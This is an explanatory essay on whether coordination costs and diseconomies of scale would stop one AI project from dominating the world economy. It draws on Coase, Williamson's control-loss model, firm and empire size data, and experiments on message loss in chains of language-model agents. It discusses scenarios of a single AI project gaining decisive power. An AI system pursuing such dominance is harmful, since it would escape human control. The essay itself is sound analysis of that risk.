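# Coordination costs and diseconomies of scale as limits on a dominant AI project

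## The argument from firms and states

Diseconomies of scale occur when an organisation's cost per unit of output rises as it grows. Economists use them to explain why large companies stop growing, and the same idea offers one reason why no state has controlled most of the world for long. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether diseconomies of scale would also stop a single AI project from dominating. An AI project here means a company, state programme or alliance that develops and runs the most advanced AI under a single leadership.

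The economic reasoning goes back to *The Nature of the Firm*, a paper by the British economist Ronald Coase (1937). Prices steer much of a market economy, but managers direct the work inside a company. Coase observed that a worker moves from department Y to department X because someone orders it. His explanation was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange, and over a long period cannot specify in advance what the supplier should do. Employment replaces those contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But if organising work inside a firm saves money, Coase asked, "Why is not all production carried on by one big firm?"

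He answered that the savings run out as a firm grows. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful. Staff may also cost more, since some people would rather run a small business than head a department in a large one. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

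The same reasoning applies to whether company A should absorb its supplier, company B. Suppose B makes a part for £100, A would need £108 to organise the same work, and the contract between them costs £5 to negotiate and enforce. A should keep buying from B, because absorbing it would add £8 in internal costs and save only £5. If the contract cost £10, a takeover would save A £2. In symbols, A gains from absorbing B only if c_A − c_B < m, where c_A and c_B are each firm's cost of organising B's work and m is the cost of the market deal.

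This inequality does not set a maximum size for a firm. Coase expected internal costs to rise with distance, the variety of the work and the likelihood of price changes, and he expected inventions to shift the balance between internal costs and the costs of trading. The telephone would enlarge firms if it cut the cost of managing more than the cost of trading, and shrink them if it cut the cost of trading more.

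### The basic terms

*Economies of scale* are falls in cost per unit as an organisation grows. A bakery's oven costs the same whether it bakes 200 loaves a day or 2,000, so it adds far less to the cost of each loaf at the higher output. *Diseconomies of scale* are rises in cost per unit as an organisation grows. They appear when the bakery has become a chain of 300 shops, and area managers, reports and meetings add more to the cost of a loaf than buying flour in bulk saves. *Diminishing returns* mean that each added unit of one input yields less than the last, as when a fourth baker at a single oven adds fewer loaves than the third did. They can arise in an organisation of any size or form.

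*Transaction costs* come from dealing with outsiders through a market. For example, a baker has to find a miller, haggle over the price and chase late deliveries. *Coordination costs* are the time, effort and errors involved in making the parts of an organisation work together, such as the half hour the night shift spends briefing the morning shift, or the duplicate flour order that results when the night shift forgets the briefing. *Agency costs* arise because the people who do the work and the people in charge want different things. Examples are the cakes a shop manager gives to friends and the camera the owner installs to prevent this.

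Writers often conflate coordination costs with agency costs, but AI might remove one and leave the other. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this point in a comment on the computer scientist Wei Dai's essay *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task humans can routinely do.) In the large companies Shah had worked for, the company's plan was so large and complex that he could not easily understand it. His own goals were not the problem, and a perfectly loyal workforce would have had the same difficulty. Later in the exchange, Shah came to think that agency problems are significantly larger than the others, though neither he nor Dai offered measurements.

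A frontier AI project today combines human staff, large stocks of specialised computer chips, and AI models. The project makes a model in a long computation called a training run. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a language model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers usually first learns to predict the next word in a text, and developers then tune it with human ratings, written principles or rewards for success at tasks. The project can run many copies of the finished model at once. Some work as AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, and agents can form teams. In an example from *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), one agent takes on a financial report, has a second find news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the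 summary itself. An AI project thus has two workforces, people and copies of its models, and growth may raise costs more in one than in the other.

### The argument step by step

Carried over from firms and states to AI, the reasoning runs:

1. No firm or state has taken and kept most of world output.
2. The main reason is that internal costs rise with size.
3. The causes of those costs would also act on an AI project.
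4. So no single AI project is likely to dominate.

One can check the opening premise against historical data on the revenues of the largest companies and the size and lifespan of empires. All of those organisations consisted of people, so the data alone are not enough to determine what an organisation made up largely of software would do.

The argument depends more on premise 2, that internal costs are the main reason. The American economist Frank Knight, whom Coase quotes, gave a general argument for it. The prospect of monopoly profit gives every firm a powerful incentive to expand without limit, so if competition survives, some equally powerful force must be making firms less efficient as they grow. But outside forces could also limit growth. In the exchange with Dai, Shah suggested, without much confidence, that monopolies often want to merge and that the law prevents them. Would-be conquerors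 have faced alliances of their neighbours. If such outside forces were the main limit, the historical record would give little comfort about an AI project that could evade the law or one that belonged to a state. The relevant evidence comes from studies of how orders and reports degrade between levels of management, of employees whose interests diverge from their employer's, and of central planning.

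Premise 3, that the same causes would act on an AI project, needs a separate answer for each cause. On agency costs, Hadfield and Koh point out that a developer training a model faces a problem economists know from contracts. Like a contract, a specification of rewards cannot cover every contingency, so the developer cannot be sure what the model is trying to achieve. On coordination costs, Tomašev and colleagues argue that AI has advantages, because agents can exchange information at very high speed and one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly, without layers of middle management. Both arguments are based on how the systems work. Experiments with teams of agents test them more directly, while the returns to a larger research effort and the physical limits of chips and data centres show whether AI projects face other constraints that human organisations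 did not.

The conclusion could fail even if all three premises held, because a large enough technical lead could outweigh rising internal costs. In the example of the £100 part, if A's technology let it do B's work for £40, and A's size doubled that to £80, A would still undercut B. How large a lead one project could gain, and how long it could keep it, depends partly on how fast the economy grows under advanced AI and how often staff leave to found competitors. Crash programmes like the Manhattan Project offer some evidence on how far a single organisation can pull ahead.

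A project might "dominate" by controlling most of world output, or by having enough advantage over all its rivals to impose its will. A company could sell most of what the world buys and still obey courts and armies that it does not command. A small state programme that could disable every other country's weapons would have great power but a tiny share of output. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "superpowers" in terms of advantage, since an AI has one only if its abilities in some strategic field substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), contrasts these with "supercapabilities", abilities that are enormous by present standards but give no dominance when rivals have them too. Diseconomies of scale bear directly on a project's share of output, but they limit its power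 over rivals only to the extent that it must be large to gain or use that power.

### Giant firms and giant AIs

The economist Robin Hanson has taken the comparison with firms furthest. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019), he recalls that Marx and Engels predicted a main monopolist would take over each industry, and that these monopolists would then merge into a few firms running everything. Many people found this plausible, and Hanson likens it to the common expectation that wars end with one empire ruling the world. Economists have since studied when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work must be tightly coordinated with the firm's core decisions, or when it is hard to write a useful contract with an outsider. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why, Hanson reports, most scholars do not expect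 unregulated firms to become huge. He thinks people who fear one giant AI are repeating the old mistake and also making a beginner's programming mistake, underestimating how hard it is to build large software systems without internal structure.

Hanson draws his picture of the alternative from Drexler, who describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Each service performs a bounded task, such as translation or engineering design, and one of them develops new services. Together they could do everything a single general system could. Drexler's case rests on specialisation. Organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations draw on largely unrelated bodies of knowledge, so merging their daily work would bring little benefit. Division of labour occurs even within single AI systems. In a 2017 translation model, a managing component passed sentence fragments to a few of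 thousands of small "expert" networks, which had specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

That translation model also shows a gap in the comparison with firms. Its experts divided the labour, but they all belonged to one system under one owner. The number of parts in an AI does not determine how many organisations control them, and Drexler does not claim that it does. He writes that if rapidly improving private tools caused progress to accelerate steeply, wide gaps could open between competing groups, in effect concentrating strong capabilities in a leader. Hanson's argument also requires that separate firms would often supply the services, and for that it relies on the general economics of whether firms make or buy what they need.

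Other critics, whom Hanson quotes at length, doubt that separate services could compete even on technical performance. Shah agreed that collections of services would come first, because they need less computing power. But he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one, because in image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had beaten systems that people had divided into parts. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging them would probably be more efficient, and that combining narrow services for a new task itself requires a broad understanding of the world. The software developer Peter McCluskey was mildly persuaded by Drexler but noted that modularity, which normally makes software easier to develop, seems to matter less in machine learning.

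Developments since 2019 have favoured the critics on the technology. The services picture suggested a separate system for each task, but a single language model now solves mathematical problems, answers questions from a mass of text and writes limericks, to use Hadfield and Koh's examples. Drexler's side has fared better on the economics. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model is too expensive for the great majority of tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. They think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of specialised agents that delegate work to each other.

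Bostrom and Dai accept that internal costs limit human organisations, but argue that an AI project could escape many of these costs because its parts need not have conflicting goals.

Under Coase's theory, AI could also make firms smaller. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the efficient size of a firm may shrink, because AI agents could make it cheaper to discover prices and to negotiate and enforce contracts. It also argues that knowledge goes out of date faster, which raises the cost of keeping a broad range of skills in-house. The effect would be uneven, according to the paper, because governance rules and the cost of replacing core record systems would hold large parts of many companies together. Like the telephone, AI could cut both the cost of managing and the cost of trading, and the size of firms would depend on which fell further. Even a world of much smaller firms could contain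 a dominant AI project if most of those firms rented their agents from the same supplier.

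## How large firms and states have grown

No company comes close to producing most of the world's output. Amazon leads Fortune magazine's latest list of the 500 largest companies by revenue (2026), with $716.9 billion for 2025. That equaled 0.61% of world output that year, which was $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates according to the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026).

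Even that figure overstates Amazon's size, because revenue counts the same goods several times. Suppose a miller who grows his own wheat sells flour to a baker for £30, and the baker sells the bread for £100. Their revenues add up to £130, but the bread is worth only £100. *Value added* avoids the double counting by subtracting what a business buys from other businesses, which leaves £30 for the miller and £70 for the baker. The value added of all producers in a country, adjusted for some taxes and subsidies, equals its gross domestic product (GDP).

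Revenue can be a very misleading measure of a firm's size. In *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance*, Canbäck, Samouel and Price (2006) note that the world's four largest companies by revenue in 1994 were Japanese trading houses, which mostly bought and resold goods. *America's Largest Enterprises in 2025*, by the data company Tellusant, gives the extreme example of someone who sells a pen for a trillion and one dollars and buys it back for a trillion. That person has created the world's largest company by revenue, with a value added of one dollar.

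Amazon does not report its value added, but it can be estimated roughly by adding up profits, pay and depreciation (the wear on its equipment), which make up most of it. Amazon had an operating income of $80.0 billion in 2025. A filing by Amazon (2026) gives depreciation of $70.4 billion and share-based pay of about $19.8 billion for the twelve months to March 2026. Those items come to $170 billion, or 0.14% of world output, before cash wages. The company employs 1.5 million people, according to GeekWire's *Amazon knocks Walmart from the top spot on Fortune 500*. Assuming their cash pay and benefits average $50,000, the total would be about $245 billion, or 0.2% of world output. Staffan Canbäck's ranking in *Comparing Country and Company Size* would put Amazon 63rd among countries by value added, just above Finland.

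The 500 companies on the list employed 70.2 million people, roughly 2% of the world's workers, and had a combined revenue of $43.1 trillion, equal to 36% of world output. (Fortune's press release says two-thirds, which does not fit its own revenue figure.) Their share of production is smaller than 36%, because they buy from each other and from thousands of other suppliers. Among the large American companies that Tellusant ranks, value added, which is revenue minus those purchases, ranges from 13% of revenue at the retailer Costco to 87% at the bank Morgan Stanley. If it averaged half of revenue across the 500, they would produce about 18% of world output.

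### A century of American companies

These figures describe a single year, so they don't show whether large companies are steadily gaining on the rest. If they are, a giant might still emerge. The longest record comes from the United States, where the tax authority has published the number of businesses in each size class since 1918. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitised these records and estimated what share of all corporate assets belonged to the largest 1% and the largest 0.1% of corporations. They estimated these shares by fitting a curve, because the records group companies by size and don't list them individually. Two other methods gave almost identical results.

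Between 1931 and 2018, the share of the top 1% rose from 70% to 97%, and that of the top 0.1% from 47% to 88%. Sales also became more concentrated, though less so. The top 1% of corporations by sales made 60% of all sales in 1959 and 80% in 2018. Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services and trade afterwards.

The top 0.1% of US corporations grew from about 460 companies in 1930 to about 5,800 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. The group's share of all corporate assets nearly doubled over that period, but the average member's share fell by about 85%, from roughly 0.1% to 0.015%. A rise in the group's share therefore does not mean that one company is taking over.

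Part of that fall is arithmetic, since a group that includes more companies also includes smaller ones. Kwon and colleagues therefore also tracked fixed numbers of companies. The share of the 5,000 largest businesses followed a similar upward path, and the 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from about 20% in 1909 to over 50% by the 1970s. But they note that studies of only the very largest companies, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. Large companies have gained mainly at the expense of medium-sized ones. That would make sense if being large brings an advantage and being gigantic adds little more, although the data cannot show why the trend is weaker among the very largest companies.

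Older research found much less change. Canbäck and colleagues, who tested whether bureaucracy holds large companies back, summarise several studies of American manufacturing. One by Nutter found no overall increase in concentration between 1899 and 1939. Scherer and Ross, using Nutter's method, found that concentration rose only from 35% to 37% between 1947 and 1982. Large manufacturers' share of manufacturing employment fell from around 60% in 1979 to around 50% in 1994. Canbäck and colleagues took this as a sign that firm size is limited.

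Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study measured. Several of the older studies covered the leading few companies within each industry, but a company that expands from one industry into three can raise its share of the whole economy without raising its share of any one market. When a factory replaces workers with machines, its assets can rise while its employment falls. A study confined to manufacturing also misses the later rise in services and trade. Nutter's result is harder to reconcile with the early growth of the top 100 manufacturers, but he attributed it to new, fragmented industries appearing as old ones consolidated. For the economy as a whole, the tax records are better evidence because they cover every industry over a full century. They show no general tendency for large companies to lose ground as they grow, which counts against a simple version of the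 diseconomies argument. They also show nothing like a single firm approaching dominance.

### The largest states

States have held far larger shares of world output than any company. The best-known long-run figures come from *The World Economy: A Millennial Perspective* (2001), by the economic historian Angus Maddison. He valued output at *purchasing power parity*, which applies the same prices to the same goods everywhere, so a haircut in India counts for as much as one in New York.

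| State | Year | Share of world output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| China under the Qing dynasty | 1820 | 33% | Maddison |
| United Kingdom | 1870 | 9% (21% with British India) | Maddison |
| United States | 1950 | 27% | Maddison |

These were each state's highest shares in the years Maddison tabulated. The American share was probably higher in 1945, when much of Europe and Asia was in ruins, but he gives no world total for that year.

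The Chinese figure is the least certain. Maddison multiplied an estimate of the population, 381 million, by an assumed income of $600 a head in 1990 prices. If the true income was $500, China's share falls to about 29%. Either way, China's share was large mainly because more than a third of the world's people lived there. For modern states the choice of prices matters more. Citing IMF forecasts, Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) puts American output in 2026 at $32.6 trillion, about a quarter of the world total at market exchange rates. The American share is only about 15% of the IMF's figure for world output at purchasing power parity that year, $222.8 trillion. No plausible correction brings any of these states to half of world output, so the first premise of the argument holds for states as well as for firms.

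None of the three kept its peak share, and in each case much of the decline came from growth elsewhere. China's share shrank in the nineteenth century as Europe and North America industrialised, although rebellion and foreign wars also did great damage in China. The American economy has grown several times over since 1950, but others, above all China's, have grown faster. A state's share can therefore fall even if the state is run as well as before.

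### Standard Oil and the limits from outside

The argument's second premise is that internal costs explain this record. Standard Oil is the obvious case against it. John D. Rockefeller and his partners founded the company in Ohio in 1870, and within about a decade it controlled roughly nine-tenths of American oil refining. Its size saved it money, because it could bargain for lower rates from the railways, build its own pipelines and sell by-products that small refiners threw away. The federal government sued under the Sherman Act of 1890, the first federal law against monopoly, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. The government's complaint was that Standard Oil had shut out its competitors, not that it had become too big to manage.

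By then the company's share of refining had already slipped to around two-thirds, as drillers opened new fields in Texas and elsewhere and newcomers such as Gulf and Texaco built refineries to serve them. A more nimble management might have moved into those fields first, so internal costs may have played some part in the decline. But a court ended the company while it was still highly profitable.

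In principle, a break-up is a good test of whether a company's size raised its internal costs. If Standard Oil had been too large to run well, its parts should have refined oil more cheaply after the split. Their shares rose sharply in the years that followed, but motorists were also buying far more petrol, so share prices alone cannot show how much of the rise came from the split. Two of the largest parts merged in 1999 to form Exxon Mobil, which suggests that the owners still saw advantages in size. GeekWire lists Exxon Mobil among the ten largest American companies by revenue.

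Competition law cannot be the whole explanation, however. No national law in the United States forbade monopoly before 1890, and no company had taken over the economy by then. Today the third-largest company on Fortune's list is State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network. Its owner, the Chinese government, could merge it with any other state company, yet its revenue of $555.4 billion equals only 0.47% of world output. The government may have political reasons for keeping its companies apart, which weakens the evidence that internal costs limit their growth. Comparing similar industries in countries with strict and lax competition laws would be a better test. If the law is the main limit, companies should grow much larger where it is lax.

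Limited demand is another explanation. People spend their money on food, housing, transport, health care and other things, so a company that sold all the world's refined oil would still account for a small part of world output. To grow further, it would have to enter other industries, where its experience may be of little use. Some companies do this very well. Amazon began as a bookshop, but in 2025 its cloud-computing business brought in 18% of its sales and 57% of its operating income. To separate limited demand from internal costs, one can compare a huge company's division in a new industry with an independent company in the same trade that has similar customers and equipment. If the division does worse, internal costs are a likely reason. If it does just as well, limited demand in the original market probably held the parent back.

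New industries can hold down a company's overall share even when it is strong in its own field, as Nutter thought had happened in manufacturing. They also change which companies are at the top. By Tellusant's count, the chip designer Nvidia rose from 79th among American companies by value added in 2022 to 7th in 2025. In *America's Largest Enterprises in 2024*, Tellusant expects half of the 40 companies on its list to be new entrants over a decade. If new industries are the main reason for this turnover, the old leaders should shrink relative to the economy but keep their share of their old markets, whereas if internal costs are the main reason, they should also lose customers in those markets to smaller rivals.

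An alliance of neighbours can limit a state's growth, much as competition law limits a firm's. Napoleon controlled most of continental Europe by 1810, and Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria combined to defeat him within five years. Conquest is also expensive, because an army far from home needs long supply lines and the people it conquers may resist for decades. In 117 the Roman emperor Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia, which his predecessor had taken a year or so earlier, though no alliance of great powers had forced him out.

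The costs of conquest and government both rise with distance, so it is hard to tell which one limited an empire's size. The best evidence would be the accounts of individual provinces. If a province cost a great deal to seize but then paid for its own administration, that suggests conquest was the limit. If it kept draining the treasury even in peacetime, that suggests internal costs were. How an empire ended is also evidence. The Mongol Empire was the largest land empire in history when the Great Khan Möngke died in 1259, and it broke up because members of the ruling family fought over the succession. Napoleon's empire fell to foreign armies while his officials were still collecting taxes and conscripts.

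The historical record therefore only partly supports the second premise. At least one great empire broke up because of its internal costs, but the law broke up Standard Oil, and most of the other evidence fits more than one explanation. These explanations have different implications for AI. Limited demand would restrain an AI project much less than it restrained an oil company, because almost every industry could use the project's agents, and if they were capable enough, the project could enter new industries as they appeared. Internal costs would restrain the project only if they arise among copies of a model as they do among people.

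## Loss of information and control between levels of management

One reason to expect internal costs to rise with size is that orders and reports change as people pass them on. In experiments published in 1920 and 1932, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett had chains of people retell a passage, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and opinions sometimes turned into their opposites. In another chain, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl in turn, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

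The American economist Oliver Williamson based a theory of firm size on these experiments in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). When a company adds a level of management, every order going down and every report going up is retold one more time. The head of the company also has more to oversee in the same working day, so she knows less about each part and gives it less detailed instructions. Williamson called the combined effect *control loss*. It happens even if everyone in the company wants the same thing, so it is a coordination cost. Staff with goals of their own would add to it.

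*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes how the United Nations lost control of a soil survey in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. The local government failed to provide vehicles, so all work stopped after a few months, but the foreign experts were still there two or three years later. The UN controlled spending strictly, yet nobody at the top knew that the survey was producing nothing. Someone in the hierarchy had apparently decided not to report it, so this was partly an agency problem.

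### Williamson's model

Suppose a company has n levels, from its head to its production workers. Each manager directs s people, so the second level has s people, the third has s², and the last has s^(n−1). At each step down, subordinates carry out only a fraction a of what their superior intended. If a is 0.9, the second level carries out 90% of the head's intentions and the third carries out 81%. In general, the production workers carry out a fraction a^(n−1). If a worker who followed the plan perfectly would make one unit, the company's output is (as)^(n−1).

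Production workers earn a wage w₀, and people at each higher level earn β times as much as those just below them. Adding up all the levels gives a wage bill of almost exactly w₀sⁿ/(s − β). The company sells each unit at a price P and spends r per unit on materials and other non-wage costs. Its net revenue is therefore:

P(as)^(n−1) − w₀sⁿ/(s − β) − r(as)^(n−1)

For a worked example, let each manager direct ten people (s = 10) and earn 1.5 times as much as they do (β = 1.5). The base wage is 1, and the price minus other unit costs is 2. With a = 0.90, the results are:

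| Levels | Production workers | Share of intentions surviving | Sales minus non-wage costs | Wages | Net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 72.9% | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 65.6% | 13,122 | 11,765 | 1,357 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59.0% | 118,098 | 117,647 | 451 |
| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53.1% | 1,062,882 | 1,176,471 | −113,589 |

Managers add about 18% to the wage bill however many levels there are, so their wages do not stop the company growing. Total wages come to about 1.18 per production worker, and a worker who follows the plan perfectly brings in 2, so the company breaks even when 59% of the head's intentions survive. If 90% survive each step between levels, just over 59% remain after five steps, and a sixth step puts the company at a loss.

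If the number of levels could vary continuously, the most profitable number would be about 5.6, with about 39,000 production workers. Raising a to 0.95 increases the most profitable number to about 10.9, with about 8 billion production workers, roughly the population of the world. At 0.99, the company would have 53 levels and more workers than there are atoms in the Earth. Halving the loss at each step roughly doubles the most profitable number of steps. Each step multiplies the workforce by ten, so doubling the number of steps squares the workforce, and a small gain in fidelity can therefore remove the limit on the company's size.

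The absurd figures also come from the model's other assumptions, above all the fixed price. A company with billions of workers would produce so much that the price would fall, so limited demand would stop its growth before control loss did. The best size is very sensitive to the price even at a = 0.90. If the price minus other unit costs were 3 instead of 2, the best size would be about 275 million production workers, and if the difference were 1.3, it would be about three.

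In the simple model, *a* is also the same at every level and for every span of control. In practice, *a* varies with the span. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager directs ten people and four if each directs five, but a manager with five subordinates can spend more time on each. Williamson tried a version in which *a* depends on the average span. The model also treats work that departs from the head's intentions as worthless, although a worker who ignores a bad order may help the company.

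### Objections to the model

Control loss might depend on how managers supervise their staff. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) show that the number of levels in a hierarchy does not limit a firm's size if employees cannot tell when their superiors are monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. If a supervisor knows when her own boss is watching and checks her staff only then, her staff work only while she is checking, so the slack grows from level to level. With surprise checks, everyone has a reason to work all the time.

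Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this result needs strong extra assumptions, and that Camacho and White (1981) refuted it mathematically in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size*. They also argue more generally that Calvo and Wellisz treat control as a matter of effort, whereas Williamson was also concerned with direction. A hard-working employee who has misunderstood the plan may do more damage than a lazy one. This seems right, so surprise checks solve only part of the problem. They deal with shirking, which is an agency cost, but don't correct garbled instructions.

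The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller (1980) argued that errors grow in proportion to the length of the chain rather than compounding, and that with effective monitoring a company could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. The first point would not help large companies much. If each of ten steps lost 5% of the original message, half would be gone by the end, compared with 40% under Williamson's compounding. The claim about monitoring matters more, but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject it, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than its original.

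That reply works only if each person sees just the previous person's version. A manager who compares a sales report with the bank statements has a second source and can correct the report. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn themselves mention that Unilever's Dutch branch cultivated its works councils partly because the councils gave managers and workers another channel of information. Such checks raise *a*, but whether they can keep up as a company adds levels is an empirical question.

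Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, even if its staff are honest and its surroundings never change. In their account, a boss needs information both to give good orders and to ask good questions. If her picture of the work is slightly wrong, she asks slightly the wrong questions and gets less useful answers, which make her picture worse. They simulated one boss and one subordinate for 100 rounds of decisions. Control collapsed suddenly in eight of ten runs, and it collapsed in the other two when they extended the simulation.

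The collapse depends heavily on how they set up the simulation. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers rose and fell in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control varied without collapsing. They thought this unrealistic and raised the quality of the questions to the power 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted a message more when it made less sense to them. In the published program, no message loses more than 2% of its content, but the boss gets only 0.3% of the information she needs from sources that don't depend on her questions. If those sources supplied 5%, they would make up for the largest possible loss in every round, and control would never collapse. The simulation also has only one link, so it gives no reason to expect a large organisation to fail sooner than a partnership of two.

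### A test on American manufacturers

In 1975 Williamson published a broader theory of four kinds of bureaucratic failure in large firms. Employees lose commitment because they cannot see what their work contributes. Senior managers become insulated from staff and shareholders and pursue their own interests. The firms tend to reward seniority over results. Finally, information becomes distorted between levels, as in the 1967 model.

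Canbäck and colleagues tested this theory on 784 American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the benchmark year. They used structural equation modelling, which fits several regressions at once and can estimate unmeasured quantities, such as managers' insularity, from related measurements. They tested whether the four failures increase with the number of employees, then estimated how each failure affects a firm's growth over five years and its profitability, defined as the return on shareholders' money minus the cost of that money.

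The table gives the effects from the final model in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) and the number of firms for which each measurement was available. An effect of −0.51 means that firms one standard deviation above the average in insularity grew about half a standard deviation more slowly. A dash means that the effect is not in the final model.

| Failure | Measured by | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
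|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low commitment | Labour cost per employee | 146 | −0.13 | – |
| Insulated managers | Officers' years with the firm; age of the firm | 163; 638 | −0.51 | −0.70 |
| Weak incentives | Research spending as a share of sales | 489 | – | −0.39 |
| Distorted communication | Number of levels | 386 | – | −0.18 |

The last row is the closest to a test of the 1967 model, but the result is inconclusive. If the number of levels had no effect on profitability, chance would produce a result at least this strong about one time in five. Bigger firms had more levels, but the study did not show that the extra levels hurt them.

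The other rows have problems too. Research spending reduces profits in the year a firm pays for it, so its negative effect may have nothing to do with incentives. Old firms may grow slowly because they are in mature industries. The data have large gaps, and a snapshot of firms around a single year cannot show that bureaucracy caused the poor results. Canbäck and colleagues also re-estimated the model without the effects that were not statistically significant, which made the remaining effects look stronger. Canbäck lists a study of a single industry among the next steps needed to prove that diseconomies of scale exist.

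The study does suggest that firms can offset much of the cost of size. Economies of scale raised profitability (+0.46), and so did good governance combined with a divisional structure (+0.79), although the second estimate is much less certain. In a divisional company, the heads of separate units make most day-to-day decisions, so fewer messages need to go to the top and back. Canbäck and colleagues cite research by Armour and Teece on petrochemical companies, which found that this structure raised the return on shareholders' money by about two percentage points between 1955 and 1968.

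Canbäck reports that no American business had more than ten levels at the time of his research. In Williamson's model, a ten-level company with a = 0.90 would carry out only 39% of its head's intentions. Large companies that work tolerably well must therefore have a value of a above 0.90, find ways to repair the loss, or get useful work from people who are not following the plan.

### How well AI agents pass on messages

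An AI project could copy its leaders' instructions word for word to every agent, however many levels there were, and keep a complete record of what each agent did. It might also need fewer levels. If one agent could direct 1,000 others, three levels would cover a million workers, and 81% of the leaders' intentions would survive even at a = 0.90. With ten subordinates per manager, a million workers would need seven levels, and only 53% would survive.

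But agents still have to interpret the instructions, and if a record is too long for one agent to read, another has to summarise it. Experiments with chains of language models have begun to measure what gets lost. The experiments use short texts and simple games, and none measures exactly what Williamson defined as *a*, the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out.

The most favourable results come from agents that only have to restate a message. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) gave a model a brief containing twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and budgets, and had it pass the brief along a chain of six steps. Each step saw only the previous message. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format Zeng tried, from free prose to structured data. With a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, between 61% and 82% survived. If each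 step lost the same share of the remaining facts, the small model's results would correspond to values of a between about 0.92 and 0.97. Across that range, the company in Williamson's model goes from large to impossibly large.

Most of the strong model's small loss occurred when it first put the brief into the required format, and later steps added almost nothing. Williamson's limit depends less on the size of the loss than on whether it grows with each level, so a one-off loss like this does not limit an organization's size. If 97% of the head's intentions survived in the example company regardless of the number of levels, each new level would multiply its net revenue by ten.

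Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In a test with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway along the chain, and the wrong name reached the end in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format. Nothing in the message could have revealed the error. The change did not detectably damage the other facts. If an AI project sent a mistaken instruction to a million copies of a model, it could expect most of them to act on it.

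Zeng's agents were told to pass on everything, which may have inflated how much they retained. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which examines the methods of such experiments, warns that telling models to relay a message "as accurately as possible" may artificially raise the amount they retain. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models that repeatedly translated a text distorted it over time, though tighter instructions and less random output reduced the distortion. Zeng also cites work by Ao and colleagues in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation, and suggests that the two studies' results differ because their tasks do. Agents in a delegation chain have to transform the information at each stage, as managers usually do.

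When agents can choose what to pass on, they drop a great deal. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article about a library renovation through chains of 100 steps, telling the model at each step to share "the important parts". Of 26 details in the article, an average of 8.8 (34%) survived. Almost all the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text barely changed. Williamson's formula does not fit this pattern because it assumes a constant rate of loss, and a constant rate that left 34% after 20 steps would leave less than half a percent after 100.

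The levelling-off helps a large hierarchy only if the surviving third is what its leaders need. Names of people and places tended to survive, while vote counts, percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt tended to disappear. A leader deciding whether to fund the libraries would want to know that a councilman in the article warned that the budget would probably grow and pointed to an earlier project that had overspent by 40%.

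The loss is also large when agents have to work something out over time. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either one agent played eight rounds and remembered all of them, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, with each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models tested did worse in the chain, which after eight rounds had learned about as much as the single agent had after four. The 300-character limit was not the main obstacle, because the rules of every game fitted within it, and an agent given such a summary by the games' designers nearly always won.

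Liu then varied the chain to find the cause. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the chain did as well as the single agent, so replacing one agent with another did not itself reduce performance. When agents still received short notes but each writer could consult the full record, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. Telling the writers to record evidence or keep a structured list made little difference. Stronger models also lost information, but in harder games.

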